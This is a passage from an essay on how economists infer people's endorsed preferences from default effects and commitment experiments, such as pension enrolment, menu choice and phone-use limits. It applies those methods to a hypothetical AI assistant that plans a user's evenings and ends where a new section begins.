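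Marketing affects choices even between nearly identical products. Funds that track the same index of American shares charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten. Differences in service don't explain the gap, and it is hard to believe that anyone enjoys paying a higher fee. Beshears and colleagues are less sure about brands in general, because someone who prefers Pepsi in a blind test may really enjoy Coke more when she drinks it from a Coke bottle.

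Choices over time raise the problem of present bias, but even consistent impatience is open to question. Household savings imply that people discount the future by about 5% a year. Beshears and colleagues note that philosophers can easily defend discounting only for the risk of dying before the benefit arrives, which was 0.22% a year for a 40-year-old American in 1996. Well-being 30 years away counts for 0.23 of its full value at a 5% rate and 0.94 at a 0.22% rate, or somewhat less than 0.94 once we allow for the risk rising with age. Whether a worker saves too little therefore depends heavily on whether her impatience is a taste or an error.

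### Which enrolment rate shows what workers want?

The economist David Laibson, one of Beshears's co-authors, put the problem on a slide in a 2010 lecture, *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics*. It gives participation after a year at a typical firm under four ways of joining:

| How workers join | Participation |
|---|---|
| Opt in | 40% |
| Opt in with a much simpler form | 50% |
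| Must choose, with no default | 70% |
| Opt out | 90% |

Beside the figures, he asks, "Which is the normative preference?" He answers that evidence alone cannot settle the question, because normative preferences are philosophical constructs.

The 70% figure is a better estimate of what workers want than the others only if inertia is the main reason their behaviour differs from their preferences. It comes from the only arrangement in which everyone had to choose, but removing the default removes only one of the five warning signs. The workers were still inexperienced, still faced a complicated decision, and may still have been impatient.

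### Six ways to look past the default

Beshears and colleagues describe six methods for inferring normative preferences, and recommend using them together because each has weaknesses.

| Method | What economists observe | What they assume | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Choices, to which they fit a model of tastes and biases | Which parts of the model count as interests | The model has the wrong biases |
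| Active decisions | Choices made without a default | Inertia causes the gap between choices and interests | Other biases survive |
| Asymptotic choice | Choices of experienced people | Experience corrects errors | People get no useful feedback |
| Aggregated choices | The average choice in a group | Individual errors cancel out | Most people err in the same direction |
| Reported preferences | What people say they want | Statements reveal something about goals | People say what sounds good |
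| Informed preferences | Choices of trained people, and expert advice | Knowledge improves the choice | The "education" is really marketing |

Structural estimation is the method closest to the simulations of Alice and Beth. An economist might use data to estimate both a worker's attitude to risk and her present bias, then respect the first and discard the second. The decision to discard present bias is an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Beshears and colleagues consider it a strength of the method that economists must state such assumptions openly.

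One firm tried active decisions by telling new employees to return a form within 30 days, whether or not they wanted to join. About 95% did so, some after repeated reminders, and the firm left the rest unenrolled. Participation was between the usual opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to opt-out. Laibson adds that these employees immediately chose savings rates that they would otherwise have taken three years to reach. Active decisions and asymptotic choice rest on different assumptions but give similar answers, which is fairly good evidence that the low early rates under opt-in reflect delay.

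The best evidence for asymptotic choice comes from credit cards. New account holders pay four times as much in fees as people with at least four years' experience, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month, so they were evidently not buying a service they liked. The method is much less convincing for habits that change the person. A smoker's choices after thirty years are poor evidence of what she wanted when she started. Beshears and colleagues limit the method to stable environments.

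Averaging is similarly limited. If some workers mistakenly save slightly too much and others slightly too little, the group's average may be a sensible default for a newcomer. It would be a bad rule to impose on everyone, because it ignores real differences between people. Averaging also fails when workers err in the same direction, as they probably do when they hold too much of their employer's stock.

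Reported preferences are closer than observed choices to what a person would endorse. In a survey at one company, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving less than their ideal rate. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Researchers can also ask about preferences when there is no choice to observe, such as how many courses a diner plans, four hours before dinner, to eat. His behaviour would reveal that plan only if he had signed something like a commitment contract. But an ideal savings rate, like a smoker's wish to quit, may be only a first-order preference.

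Informed preferences are hard to obtain. Choi, Laibson and Madrian gave workers who had not enrolled a two-page survey explaining the employer match. It did not lead them to join, even though workers over 59½ could withdraw the money without penalty and were giving up a gain by not enrolling. Their refusal would be strong evidence that they did not want to join if the survey had informed them well, but Beshears and colleagues conclude that small amounts of education may mean very little. That seems right here, though one could always defend any theory about what people want against the evidence of their choices by saying that they needed more education.

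Beshears and colleagues would let governments offer advice only where the different measures tend to agree and people can ignore the advice. Where the measures conflict, they would have the government withdraw. They think an opt-out savings plan passes this test. But agreement is weaker support when the measures share a flaw. Active decisions, long-run choices and group averages could all agree because everyone involved is impatient.

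### Counting only choices that do not conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank options without guessing which choices are mistakes. Under their rule, roughly, option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They show that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some choice. Bernheim later described the framework as defining welfare directly in terms of choice, without appealing to well-being or underlying objectives.

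Applied to savings, the rule ranks joining above staying out for a worker who would join under both opt-in and opt-out. It gives no ranking for the people whose behaviour created the puzzle: workers who join only when joining is the default, and present-biased investors, whose early and late choices conflict.

Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements so that the rule can rank more options. An economist can exclude "suspect" choices, made when something impaired a person's attention, use of information or ability to carry out a decision. If the economist excludes choices made under opt-in enrolment because procrastination affected them, a worker who follows the default counts as wanting to join. If the economist instead excludes choices made under opt-out enrolment because the worker never read the letter, the same worker counts as wanting to stay out. Both exclusions are plausible, so choosing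 between them requires the judgement that the basic rule did not need.

The rule is also hard to apply, because an employer's records usually show each worker's choice under only one default. Nobody can tell from them which workers would have chosen differently under the other.

### Learning from the people who ignore the default

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives a way around this problem for groups of workers. The method assumes that the default does not change what anyone prefers, and that workers hired under opt-in and automatic enrolment are alike. It also assumes that anyone who would make the same choice under both rules prefers that choice, and that nobody would join under opt-in but leave under automatic enrolment.

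Take 100 workers at Laibson's typical firm. Under opt-in, 40 of them join. They acted against the default, so they would have joined under opt-out as well. Under opt-out, 10 leave the plan, and these would have stayed out under opt-in. The other 50 do whatever the default is. Among the 50 workers who ignore it, the share who prefer to join is

40 / (40 + 10) = 80%

Suppose *a* is the share of workers who join under opt-in and *b* is the share who join under opt-out. Among workers who ignore the default, the share who prefer to join is *a* / (*a* + 1 − *b*). This can be calculated without identifying those workers individually.

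The four assumptions imply only that between 40% and 90% of the whole workforce prefer to join. To extend the 80% to everyone, an economist has to assume that workers who follow the default have the same mix of preferences as those who ignore it. Goldin and Reck call this consistency independence. The assumption is false at the typical firm if the 70% who join when they must choose are the workers who prefer to join. In every 100 workers, joining would then suit 30 of the 50 default-followers, or 60%.

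Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large health care and insurance company that switched to opt-out in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% before the switch and 85.9% after it. So 63.2% of workers ignored the default, and 77.7% of those preferred to join. The answer for everyone else depends on the assumption:

| Assumption about default-followers | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all workers |
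|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| Same preferences as workers who ignore the default | 78% | 78% |
| Same preferences as those of similar pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| Within each such group, they have the least at stake | 56% | 69% |

The simplest assumption looks wrong, because groups of employees who more often ignored the default were also keener to join. Compared with workers earning under $20,000, those earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to ignore the default and, among those who ignored it, about 41 points more likely to prefer joining. The last two rows adjust for some of this difference in separate ways, and in both, most default-followers still prefer to join. That majority is therefore fairly believable, though its estimated size could easily be off by several points.

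A firm could learn more about the default-followers by making it easier to choose. Suppose the typical firm randomly gives some workers a simpler form for joining or leaving, and among them 52% join under opt-in and 82% stay in under opt-out (these figures are invented). Then 52 + 18 = 70 workers in every 100 ignore the default, up from 50. Of the 20 who start to ignore it, 12 join, so 60% of this group prefer to join. Goldin and Reck call such a form a decision quality instrument. The firm still learns nothing directly about the 30 who follow the default, whose preferences may be different again.

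Without the assumption that nobody reverses the default, the share of the company's workers who prefer to join could be as low as 35%, even though 49% joined when they had to opt in. This would happen if 14.1% of workers joined only when staying out was the default, and every worker whose choice depended on the default preferred to stay out. It is unlikely that so many workers would go against the default, and Goldin and Reck found no group in which the switch to opt-out lowered enrolment.

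A bias that operates under both defaults is a more serious problem. If a worker stays out under either rule because she is impatient, the method counts staying out as what she wants. Goldin and Reck considered this possibility because young, low-paid employees were the least inclined to join. They found that the groups most inclined to join were also the most likely to stay at the company for two years, after which the employer's contributions became fully theirs. Workers who expected to leave early therefore had a good reason not to join. This eases the concern but doesn't rule out impatience, since impatient people may also leave jobs sooner.

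### Is there a rational agent inside?

Goldin and Reck ask what share of the people who follow the default prefer to join, which assumes that each of them has a preference that the default has hidden. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, had already criticised similar work for making this assumption. They argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and see their own job as working out what that inner agent would have chosen.

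One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just been given a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Others, asked to choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups could go home with a mug or with money, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, and call the result SuperReasoner. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would bring, but these facts may not determine how he ranks the two. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does. He could also adopt a fixed preference to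 be consistent, but he would be inventing it, so we would learn nothing about Joe from it.

They accept that some choices are plain mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, it is fair to assume customers would rather pay less. They also accept that an economist may need to adjust inconsistent choices to fit a model, much as a statistician has to assign one address to someone with two homes. They call this regularisation, and object only when economists claim to have discovered what the person really wanted. Armstrong made a similar concession when he said his procedure synthesises a utility function.

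The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose account of preference Infante and colleagues had criticised, replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). He identified and questioned three criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. In a rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised, but they still thought his reply implicitly relied on an inner rational agent.

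*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence based on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. An economist can judge someone's preferences by their coherence without supposing that a perfect reasoner exists inside her. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it helps less with the mug, because a person who always values it at $3.12 is as coherent as one who always values it at $7.12. Thoma (2020) considers the critique powerful and asks how economists can still measure people's welfare without being paternalistic.

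For savings, the objection most weakens claims about people who follow the default. Some of them may have no view about joining until a form prompts one. Goldin and Reck allow for this, and note that an economist who thinks such people lack relevant preferences should go no further than the figure for people who ignore the default. But the workers who said they were saving less than their ideal rate did have a view, so the objection can't apply to everyone who follows the default.

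Infante and colleagues also mention that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices, which is a meta-preference. A worker could know that she follows defaults, be content with that, and resent an economist who treated it as a defect to correct.

### Accepting an assistant's decisions by default

Suppose an AI assistant plans a woman's evenings unless she objects, and she doesn't object for a month. She may like the plans, or she may intend to start making her own next week, trust that the assistant knows best, or not have read the messages. Thirty accepted plans are weak evidence of approval, because accepting them took no action. A longer record may not be much better evidence, because she never sees the evenings she would have planned herself.

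The obvious test is to change the default so that the assistant plans nothing unless she asks. If she stops delegating, her earlier acceptance depended on the default, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not determine which arrangement is better for her. Goldin and Reck's formula would estimate the share of users who prefer to delegate, but it could not show whether this woman is one of them.

Their assumptions also fit an assistant less well than a pension plan. They argue that employees did not treat the default as advice, because workers hired before the switch did not move their contributions towards the new default rate. But people use an assistant partly for its advice. If it stops proposing plans, a user may conclude that it no longer thinks it can plan her evenings well, so changing the default may also change her preference.

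Requiring an active decision every evening would also take away part of what a willing delegator wants, which is to avoid making decisions. A retirement enrolment form doesn't have this problem, because it is separate from the savings plan and a worker can fill it in once with little effort. Asking the delegator once every few months who should plan her evenings would interfere less.

A user who delegates whatever the default is may still wish she didn't want to delegate. Goldin and Reck's method would correctly classify her as preferring to delegate, but it doesn't show whether she endorses that preference.

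## Commitment experiments, in which people restrict their own later choices

In a commitment experiment, a researcher offers to remove or penalise some of a person's later options and records who accepts. Accepting takes a deliberate step. Retirement-savings records instead show how workers respond to choices arranged by their employer, and a worker can stay with a default through inertia.

A person whose desires give her no trouble has no reason to accept an offer to remove one of her later options, because she can ignore any option she doesn't want. Someone who pays to remove an option must expect that having it would make her worse off. The most obvious explanation is that she expects to feel a desire she would rather not act on, or would rather not have to resist. Choosing a smaller set of options is therefore the most direct behavioural sign of an unendorsed desire. The detours that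 simulated agents take around donut shops are similar evidence, but they depend on the street layout. In a commitment experiment, the experimenter can offer the same lunch with and without the tempting option and change nothing else.

### What a menu is worth

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, turned this idea into a formula. A menu is the set of options a person will have later. In the morning she picks a menu, and at lunchtime she picks a meal from it. Each meal has a considered value u, which is what it is worth to her in the morning if nothing else will be available. It also has a temptation value v, which measures her urge to eat it at lunchtime. The value of a menu A is

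U(A) = max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum is taken over the items in A. At lunchtime she eats whatever has the highest u + v. If something more tempting is on the menu, she has to resist it, and the cost of resisting is the difference between the two temptation values.

Suppose salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and cake has u = 2. The value of a menu with both then depends on how tempting the cake is:

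| Cake's v | Salad only | Salad and cake | Cake only | What she eats from the full menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Salad, without a struggle |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Salad, at a cost of 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Cake |

When v = 4, cake scores 2 + 4 = 6 at lunchtime and salad scores 5, so she eats the cake. The full menu is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as cake alone. When v = 2, cake scores 4 and she eats the salad, but the full menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3 because resisting is unpleasant. In both cases she would rather have the cake removed. She would give up at most 3 units to have it removed, however strong the craving, because she stops resisting once v passes 3.

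In the usual models of present bias, a person cares only about what she ends up eating. She would pay to remove the cake if she expected to eat it, as in the last row, but never if she expected to resist.

Watching her eat lunch reveals only the sum u + v. A woman who resists a cake with u = 2 and v = 2 eats the same lunches as a woman for whom cake has a considered value of 4 and no pull. Their choices of menu differ, because only the first would pay to have the cake removed. Gul and Pesendorfer show that, under their assumptions, a person's ranking of menus identifies both functions, apart from the choice of zero point and units. The value of a one-item menu gives u. To find v, an observer takes a menu from which she would resist the most tempting item, changes that item slightly, and measures how much the menu's value changes.

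The central assumption, "set betweenness", is that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. This holds if only the most tempting item matters and an option she doesn't choose can never help her. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves mention that temptation might build up as a menu gets longer, which would violate the assumption. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that set betweenness also excludes other plausible kinds of temptation, and they propose weaker conditions.

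Gul and Pesendorfer's model also makes an assumption about whose view counts. Older models treat the morning self and the lunchtime self as two people with different preferences, so removing the cake helps one and harms the other. Gul and Pesendorfer instead give the person a single, stable ranking of menus, by which she is unambiguously better off without the cake. But this is the ranking she has in the morning, and nothing in her choices makes it more her own than what she wants at lunchtime.

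Neither function is a meta-preference, and neither were the rewards of Peysakhovich's two systems, but the middle row comes closer to one than Beth's detour did. Beth avoided the donut shop because she would have gone in. A woman who expects to eat the salad anyway, and still pays to have the cake removed, is paying to avoid the temptation. She may wish she didn't have the craving, or she may only want to avoid the effort of resisting it.

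### Paying to lose an option one would not take

*Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) used an experiment with 120 participants at New York University to test whether such people exist. Each participant wrote down a strange event from their own life. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened it in front of everyone and looked surprised. The participants then did a dull 45-minute task. They watched a four-digit number that changed every second, and at five random moments they had to type in the last number they had seen. Each correct answer earned $2, but anyone who read the story during the task could earn money for only four of the five answers.

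Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and the option to decide during the task. Half the time, the computer assigned the third menu regardless of the ranking. Otherwise it drew a menu at random, with better odds for those ranked higher. Toussaert could therefore observe people who had asked to have the story removed but could still choose it during the task, a situation rarely found in ordinary records.

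Forty-three people (36%) ranked no access first, the open choice second and guaranteed access last, as in the middle row of the table. Random ranking would have put about 8% of people in this group. Only 2.5% gave the ranking of someone who expects to give in. Toussaert also asked people how much they would give to get a menu they preferred, either in money (up to 50 cents) or in extra work (up to ten minutes). When she reclassified them by these answers, the group of 43 shrank to 28, or 23%.

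Twenty-seven of the 43 faced the open choice, and one of them read the story. Among the other participants given this choice, a quarter read it. Eight of these others had ranked no access and the open choice equally, which suggests that the story did not tempt them. Seven of the eight left it unread. Someone who saw only the task would therefore see two groups ignoring the story, with no reason to think that one was struggling to do so.

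There is another way to explain the middle row. Suppose that on two days out of three the cake overwhelms a woman and she eats it, and on the third it does not tempt her at all. On average, the full menu is worth

(2/3)(2) + (1/3)(5) = 3

to her, exactly as it is to the woman who always resists at a cost of 2. The ranking of menus cannot separate the two, so Toussaert also asked participants what they expected to do. Paying people for accurate forecasts of their own behaviour would give them a reason to make the forecast come true. She instead paid them to guess what someone with the same ranking would do. Only one of the 43 guessed that this person would read the story.

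Participants who said they were interested in the story would also pay more to lose access to it, an average of $0.20 compared with $0.07 for those who were not, counting extra minutes as money. But people who admitted some chance of reading it would pay no more than people who were sure they wouldn't. Resisting the story may also have used up attention, as 52% of participants without access got all five answers right, compared with 32% of those with the open choice. That gap was only marginally significant after adjusting for how rankings affected who got which menu, and Toussaert warns that the study was too small to measure it well.

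The experiment is good evidence that people can be tempted without showing it in their behaviour, though the sums were tiny and everything happened within two hours. It is less clear what the participants were rejecting. Reading the story cost $2, so a person could want the option removed to protect her earnings and concentration while being happy to be curious. People also choose smaller menus to avoid regret or the trouble of deciding. Eight participants ranked the open choice last, below even guaranteed access, which violates set betweenness. Perhaps they expected to feel guilty if they read the story when they could have refrained.

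### Limits on phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment in which people could limit their own phone use. The researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and analysed data from 1,933 of them. All installed an app that recorded their screen time. A random 60% could also use it to set daily limits on any app, with changes taking effect the next day. Once a user reached a limit, the phone blocked the app. A second random draw determined whether users could override the block immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

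The study ran for twelve weeks after the limits became available, in the spring and summer of 2020. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps it focused on, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Access to limits cut daily use by 22 minutes, or 16% relative to the control group. Participants received no reward for setting limits, yet in the final weeks 78% of those with access still had limits strict enough to have cut their original use. When Allcott and colleagues offered to buy the feature back for three weeks, participants required $4.20 on average. A fifth would have turned down $10 to keep the limits, but about two-fifths would not have given up any money for them.

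These figures are unusually high for a commitment device. In a 2015 experiment that Toussaert cites, 59% of people wanted commitment when it was free, but almost nobody wanted it when it cost 25 cents. Phone limits may be more attractive because people can adjust them daily for each app and can usually override them.

The limits people chose would have cut their original use by 53 minutes a day. Actual use of the six kinds of app fell by less than half that, mainly because people overrode their own limits. The phone data therefore contain two conflicting sets of decisions, the limits and the overrides, and an assistant that learned from them would have to determine which to follow. An override after a 20-minute wait seems more likely to be a deliberate exception than an instant one, but it could still be a lapse. Allcott and colleagues left the comparison of different delays to a separate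 paper.

About half the time saved on the six kinds of app went to other apps on the same phone. Someone who limits Facebook and plays a game instead may have lost an unwanted desire, or may be satisfying the same desire in another way. The people with limits did report fewer signs of addiction, such as using the phone mindlessly, and were more likely to think the phone made their lives better. The effect on their general well-being was small and not statistically significant.

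A separate random quarter of the participants were paid $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use of these apps over three weeks. Their use was lower by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, by 19 minutes in the next three weeks and by 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. The lasting effect, which participants correctly predicted, suggests that using the apps strengthens the desire to use them. It also gives people another reason to want such an incentive, since a few weeks of using a phone less may leave them wanting it less. A person who accepted the payments for that reason would be trying to change her desire, which is closer to acting on a meta-preference than blocking an app is.

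From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps. They started with the 22 minutes that limits removed, then accounted for how each day's use increases the next day's, which brought the total to 48 minutes. The estimate depends on the assumed shapes of demand and habit. It also depends on defining a self-control problem as using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. If a woman plans to spend twenty minutes on YouTube, spends an hour and is glad she did, the extra forty minutes still count as a problem. Platforms that treat time spent as a measure of value assume the opposite, and the data support that assumption no better.

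A Brookings policy brief from June 2026 still relies on the same 2020 experiment to attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction. The participants volunteered through advertisements on the platforms under study, and they were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults overall. The experiment also took place in the first months of the pandemic, when 88% of them said they were using their phones more. It is therefore uncertain how well the figure describes other users or the apps of 2026. The gap between how people plan to use their phones and how they actually use them seems likely to persist, but it could have grown or shrunk.

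### Contracts to exercise more, and less

At the start of the phone study, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits. Many set them anyway, possibly to be polite. The surveys had asked people for their ideal use, shown them how to set limits and encouraged them to set limits that matched that ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

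A gym experiment shows how serious this problem can be. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 people commitment contracts about how often they would go to the gym. The contracts restricted or penalised people's choices and had no financial upside, so they were useful only to people who wanted to control their own later behaviour. Some people accepted a contract to go more often, but some of them also accepted one to go less often.

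Hardly anyone has a self-control problem that both contracts would solve. A person who skips the gym when she meant to go might want a penalty for skipping, but the other contract would penalise her for going. It is more likely that some people accepted whatever the experimenter offered, or could not work out what an unfamiliar contract was worth.

Random mistakes alone can produce a lot of apparent demand for commitment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two opposite contracts are each worth −$2 to everyone, and that people misjudge each contract's value by an amount that varies around zero with a standard deviation of $4. About 31% will overestimate a given contract by more than $2 and sign it. Roughly one person in ten will sign both if the two mistakes are unrelated, and more will if a general wish to please affects both decisions. Nobody in this example benefits from either contract,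 so mistakes can only raise the apparent demand.

Offering contracts in opposite directions, such as one to exercise more and one to exercise less, is a useful check on all such experiments. A researcher who had offered only the contract to exercise more would have counted every acceptance as a sign of self-knowledge.

Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why their own results are less vulnerable. Their participants kept the limits in place for weeks, rather than making a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The effect was still 19 minutes a day in the last week, long after the final survey. Politeness might explain why someone sets a limit while filling in a survey, but it is an unlikely reason to keep one for weeks. People who set tighter limits also scored higher on measures of phone addiction and were keener to cut down, whereas Carrera and colleagues found no similarly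 strong connection at the gym.

The third reason is a different way of measuring demand, which Carrera and colleagues also favour. Participants chose between the payments for reduced phone use and a fixed sum. A woman who expects to earn $50 from the payments should prefer a fixed $50 if she has no self-control problem, because she can then use her phone as she likes. If she prefers the payments, she is giving up some freedom to get an incentive. Asking for the exact sum at which she would switch also helps, because some people will state too high a sum and others too low, and these errors tend to cancel in an average, unlike errors in yes-or-no decisions about a worthless contract. On average, the phone users valued the payments as people with self-control problems would, and 24% said they wanted to give themselves an incentive even if it meant less money.

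### Who turns commitment down?

People will pay to prevent a lapse only if they expect it. In the model that Allcott and colleagues use, people using an app choose as if each minute had an extra value of γ, but beforehand they expect that extra value to be γ̃. Their overuse depends on γ, while their interest in limits depends on γ̃. Someone with a large γ and γ̃ = 0, who is as naive as Alice was about the donuts, overuses her phone every day and sees no point in a limit.

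Take-up of commitment can therefore be lowest among the people with the worst self-control problems. In two field experiments on food that Toussaert describes, people who committed to their advance choices were less likely to have switched to unhealthier items before. In a study at a large company, many of the people who committed to more gym visits already went often. Other studies have found a weak positive connection between inconsistency and demand for commitment. Among Toussaert's 43 participants, those most confident of resisting the story seemed, if anything, willing to pay more to have it removed.

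Comparing people's forecasts with their later behaviour can reveal this kind of blindness without any offer of commitment. In the phone study, members of the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use, by an average of 6 minutes a day, or 4%, although the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The error is small, so most of these people seem to have known roughly what they would do. But an accurate forecast doesn't show whether a person approves of what she forecasts, and a forecast may be wrong just because she had a busy week.

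People who know exactly how tempted they will be may also decline, because they don't know what else will happen. Return to the cake with v = 2, and suppose that one day in four is somebody's birthday, when eating cake with friends has a considered value of 12. If the woman must decide in advance whether to ban cake, a ban gains her 2 on ordinary days and costs her 12 − 5 = 7 on birthdays:

(3/4)(2) − (1/4)(7) = −0.25

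She keeps cake available, although it bothers her three days out of four, because with these numbers a ban is worthwhile only if fewer than two days in nine are birthdays. Her refusal to ban cake would look the same as that of a woman who is never tempted by it.

Even in Toussaert's laboratory, where little could happen to change anyone's mind, 41 of the 120 participants initially ranked the open choice above both other menus. The best response is to offer commitments with exceptions. A phone limit with a 20-minute override causes little trouble when someone needs the app, so refusing it is better evidence that they are content with their phone use than refusing an absolute ban. However, an easy exception also makes it easier to give in to temptation, so accepting the limit is weaker evidence of how strongly they reject that temptation.

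### Plans that change for good reasons

Broken plans alone, without a commitment experiment, do not establish present bias. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20% chose one when they were unexpectedly allowed to change their choice on the day. Economists often cite this as a clear case of present bias, but *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with no present bias could produce a reversal of this kind.

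Their explanation uses changes in appetite. Suppose that on any given day a person has a 20% chance of feeling gorged, in which case the unhealthy snack is worth 5 units less to her than the healthy one. Otherwise it is worth 1 unit more. A week ahead she doesn't know how she will feel, so the expected advantage of the unhealthy snack is

(0.2)(−5) + (0.8)(1) = −0.2

and she sensibly chooses the healthy one. On the day, she has an 80% chance of wanting the unhealthy snack and switching. She has learned something about her appetite, and no part of her disapproves of the change.

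A small adjustment to their numbers fits the original figures. If the unhealthy snack is worth 4 units less on the gorged days, the expected difference is zero, so a group of such people could split evenly in advance. Only 20% would choose the healthy snack on the day. Forty per cent of the group would switch from healthy to unhealthy and 10% the other way, in line with Read and van Leeuwen's report that switches to the unhealthy snack were far more common.

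This works because choices show which snack a person prefers on each day but not by how much, so a rare day when the stakes are high can outweigh many days when they are low. Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version for options that lie along a line, such as how many hours to work, where each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. If an observer knows a person's complete early ranking, the data rule out consistent preferences only if the person ranks one option above another in advance and then *always* ranks them the other way when the time comes. If she sticks to her early ranking even occasionally, changing circumstances can explain her choices. Strack and Taubinsky say that actual data rarely, if ever, contain such perfect reversals.

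The size of the bias is just as uncertain. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person divides a task between two days. In advance she splits it equally, but on the first day she does 45% on average. They fit the present-bias factor β to these data under fourteen combinations of assumptions about how quickly effort becomes unpleasant and about what she learns and when. All fourteen fit the data perfectly, yet the estimates of β range from 0.15, an extreme present bias, to 8.17, which would mean caring far more about the future than the present. Economists' usual assumptions give 0.82 or 0.67.

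Strack and Taubinsky conclude that adding data on whether people accept offers of commitment does not solve this identification problem, even though a change in appetite gives nobody a reason to remove an option in advance. In one effort experiment they re-examined, the added data barely narrowed the range of possible preferences. This is partly because people may accept by mistake, and people with a real bias may refuse because they value flexibility.

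Strack and Taubinsky do offer a way to identify time inconsistency, which the published version of 2026 describes as "pricing out" the alternatives. The researcher measures how much money each option is worth to the person, both in advance and on the day, using money whose value to her does not change in between, such as a payment far in the future. In the snack example, she would pay $5 for the healthy snack on a gorged day and $1 for the unhealthy one on other days, so on average the healthy snack is worth $0.20 more to her. If she would also pay $0.20 for it in advance, her preferences are consistent. If she would pay $3 in advance, changing appetites cannot explain the difference. They show that time inconsistency is identifiable with these measurements, but the method requires far more than a record of choices.

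A difference in prices would still not show which price she endorses. It could also come from a factual mistake, since the calculation assumes she correctly predicts how often she will feel gorged. Like any test for reversals, this one would also miss a stable desire that she does not endorse.

### Offering the delegator a lock

An AI assistant could make a similar offer to the woman who lets it plan her evenings. On Sunday she could lock it out of her evening plans until the following Sunday. If she accepts, pays a little for the lock and renews it for several weeks, she probably does not want to act on her wish to delegate, at least on those evenings. Accepting once would be much weaker evidence, particularly if the assistant proposed the lock, because she might take the proposal as advice or agree to be polite.

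The assistant could test for this by also offering the opposite contract, in which it plans every evening and she cannot take over. A willing delegator might like that, because she would no longer be asked. If a user accepts both offers, the assistant has learned little about her. It could also ask her to predict how often she would delegate without a lock, then compare her prediction with what she does in an unlocked week. It could go further, as Toussaert did, and sometimes withhold the lock from people who asked for it. That is harder to justify when they lose a week of evenings than when they lose the chance to avoid a story, as in Toussaert's experiment.

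Even if she accepts sincerely and repeatedly, her meta-preference remains partly uncertain. She may want to stop wishing to delegate. Or she may be content with that wish but need to practise before a trip without the assistant, just as Frankfurt's doctor would lock away the drug even though he is pleased to have the craving. Or she may have nothing against delegating but distrust this assistant with her diary. Asking her why would help, as would checking whether she locks out every assistant or only this one.

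Her refusal would be still harder to interpret. A willing delegator has no use for the lock, and an indifferent one may not bother with it. An unwilling delegator may refuse it because she believes she will start planning for herself next week, or because she wants the assistant available in case she comes home exhausted. If she feels no desire to plan, even when choosing a week ahead, then delegating has the higher considered value in Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, and the lock has no temptation to remove.

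A lock would restrict what she can do without changing what she wants. An offer meant to change the desire might suit her better, such as planning one easy evening a week herself for a month in the hope of coming to enjoy it. The phone study suggests that a few weeks of different behaviour can weaken a habit, and that people can foresee this. If she accepted such an offer while still preferring, every evening, to let the assistant decide, her acceptance would be better evidence about her meta-preference than her refusal of any lock.

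## Reflection experiments, in which people revise their choices

A woman who pays to lock an assistant out of her evenings shows that she wants fewer options, but not why. In a reflection experiment, the researcher finds out which rule she wants her choices to follow, shows her a choice of hers that breaks it, and lets her change either the rule or the choice. The researcher then treats the one she keeps as endorsed and the one she changes or drops as a mistake.

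The method relies on the normative assumption that a participant's second decision deserves more weight than her first. The usual defence is that she knows more the second time, because she can now see how the rule applies to the choice. But she has also just learned that a researcher noticed an inconsistency in her answers, so she may revise her choice because she feels caught out rather than because she understands something new.

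### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

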